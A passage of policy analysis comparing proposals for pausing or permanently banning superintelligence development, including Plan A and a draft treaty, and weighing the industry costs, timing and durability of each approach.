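Barnett's argument for acting early is partly political, since he expects the companies' influence and investors' commitments to keep growing. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting on technical grounds, because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous, and once a dangerous one exists, governments will have to control the chips that run it as well as those that train new ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

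The invented company also has more income at stake as its launch approaches. A permanent ban would cost it $593bn today but $744bn after two more years of work. If a two-year pause came first, the launch would be no closer when the pause ended, and the ban would still cost $593bn. A pause therefore removes one source of growing resistance, but not all of them, since the company would still earn $60bn from its existing products, enough to pay for far more lobbying than the AI industry has ever done.

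Demanding a ban now may fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to accept their treaty, so they suggest a gradual approach that begins with transparency and measures to build trust. Barnett also does not recommend a ban. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and monitor AI capabilities closely, so that they can still restrain development later. Belfield likewise expects controls to develop step by step over years or decades.

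The AI Futures Project goes furthest to accommodate the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China let existing developers keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause development at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use systems at that level to study how to make superintelligence safe. The plan is closer to a slowdown for its first years, though Semafor calls it a temporary pause.

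Plan A's defenders doubt that a much longer halt could last. The New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A also assumes that each side could hide 1.5 per cent of its chips, which might produce a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt of about five years might be too short to solve the safety problems. They would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if safety research went well.

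Plan A might win companies' consent because it promises them enormous growth and, eventually, superintelligence. That promise also makes it a poor first step towards a permanent ban. By the mid-2030s the developers would be far richer, and a government that then permanently banned superintelligence would break the promise that had secured their cooperation. A short, complete pause would leave them less rich than Plan A would, but its supporters would have to get a second law through Congress before the pause expired.

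If the aim is a permanent ban, enacting a narrow one first and leaving any broad pause until later would cost industry less, because a pause would disrupt developers' work much sooner. This advantage shrinks as companies commit more money to superintelligence, and it disappears if they expect regulators to keep extending the ban to ordinary products.
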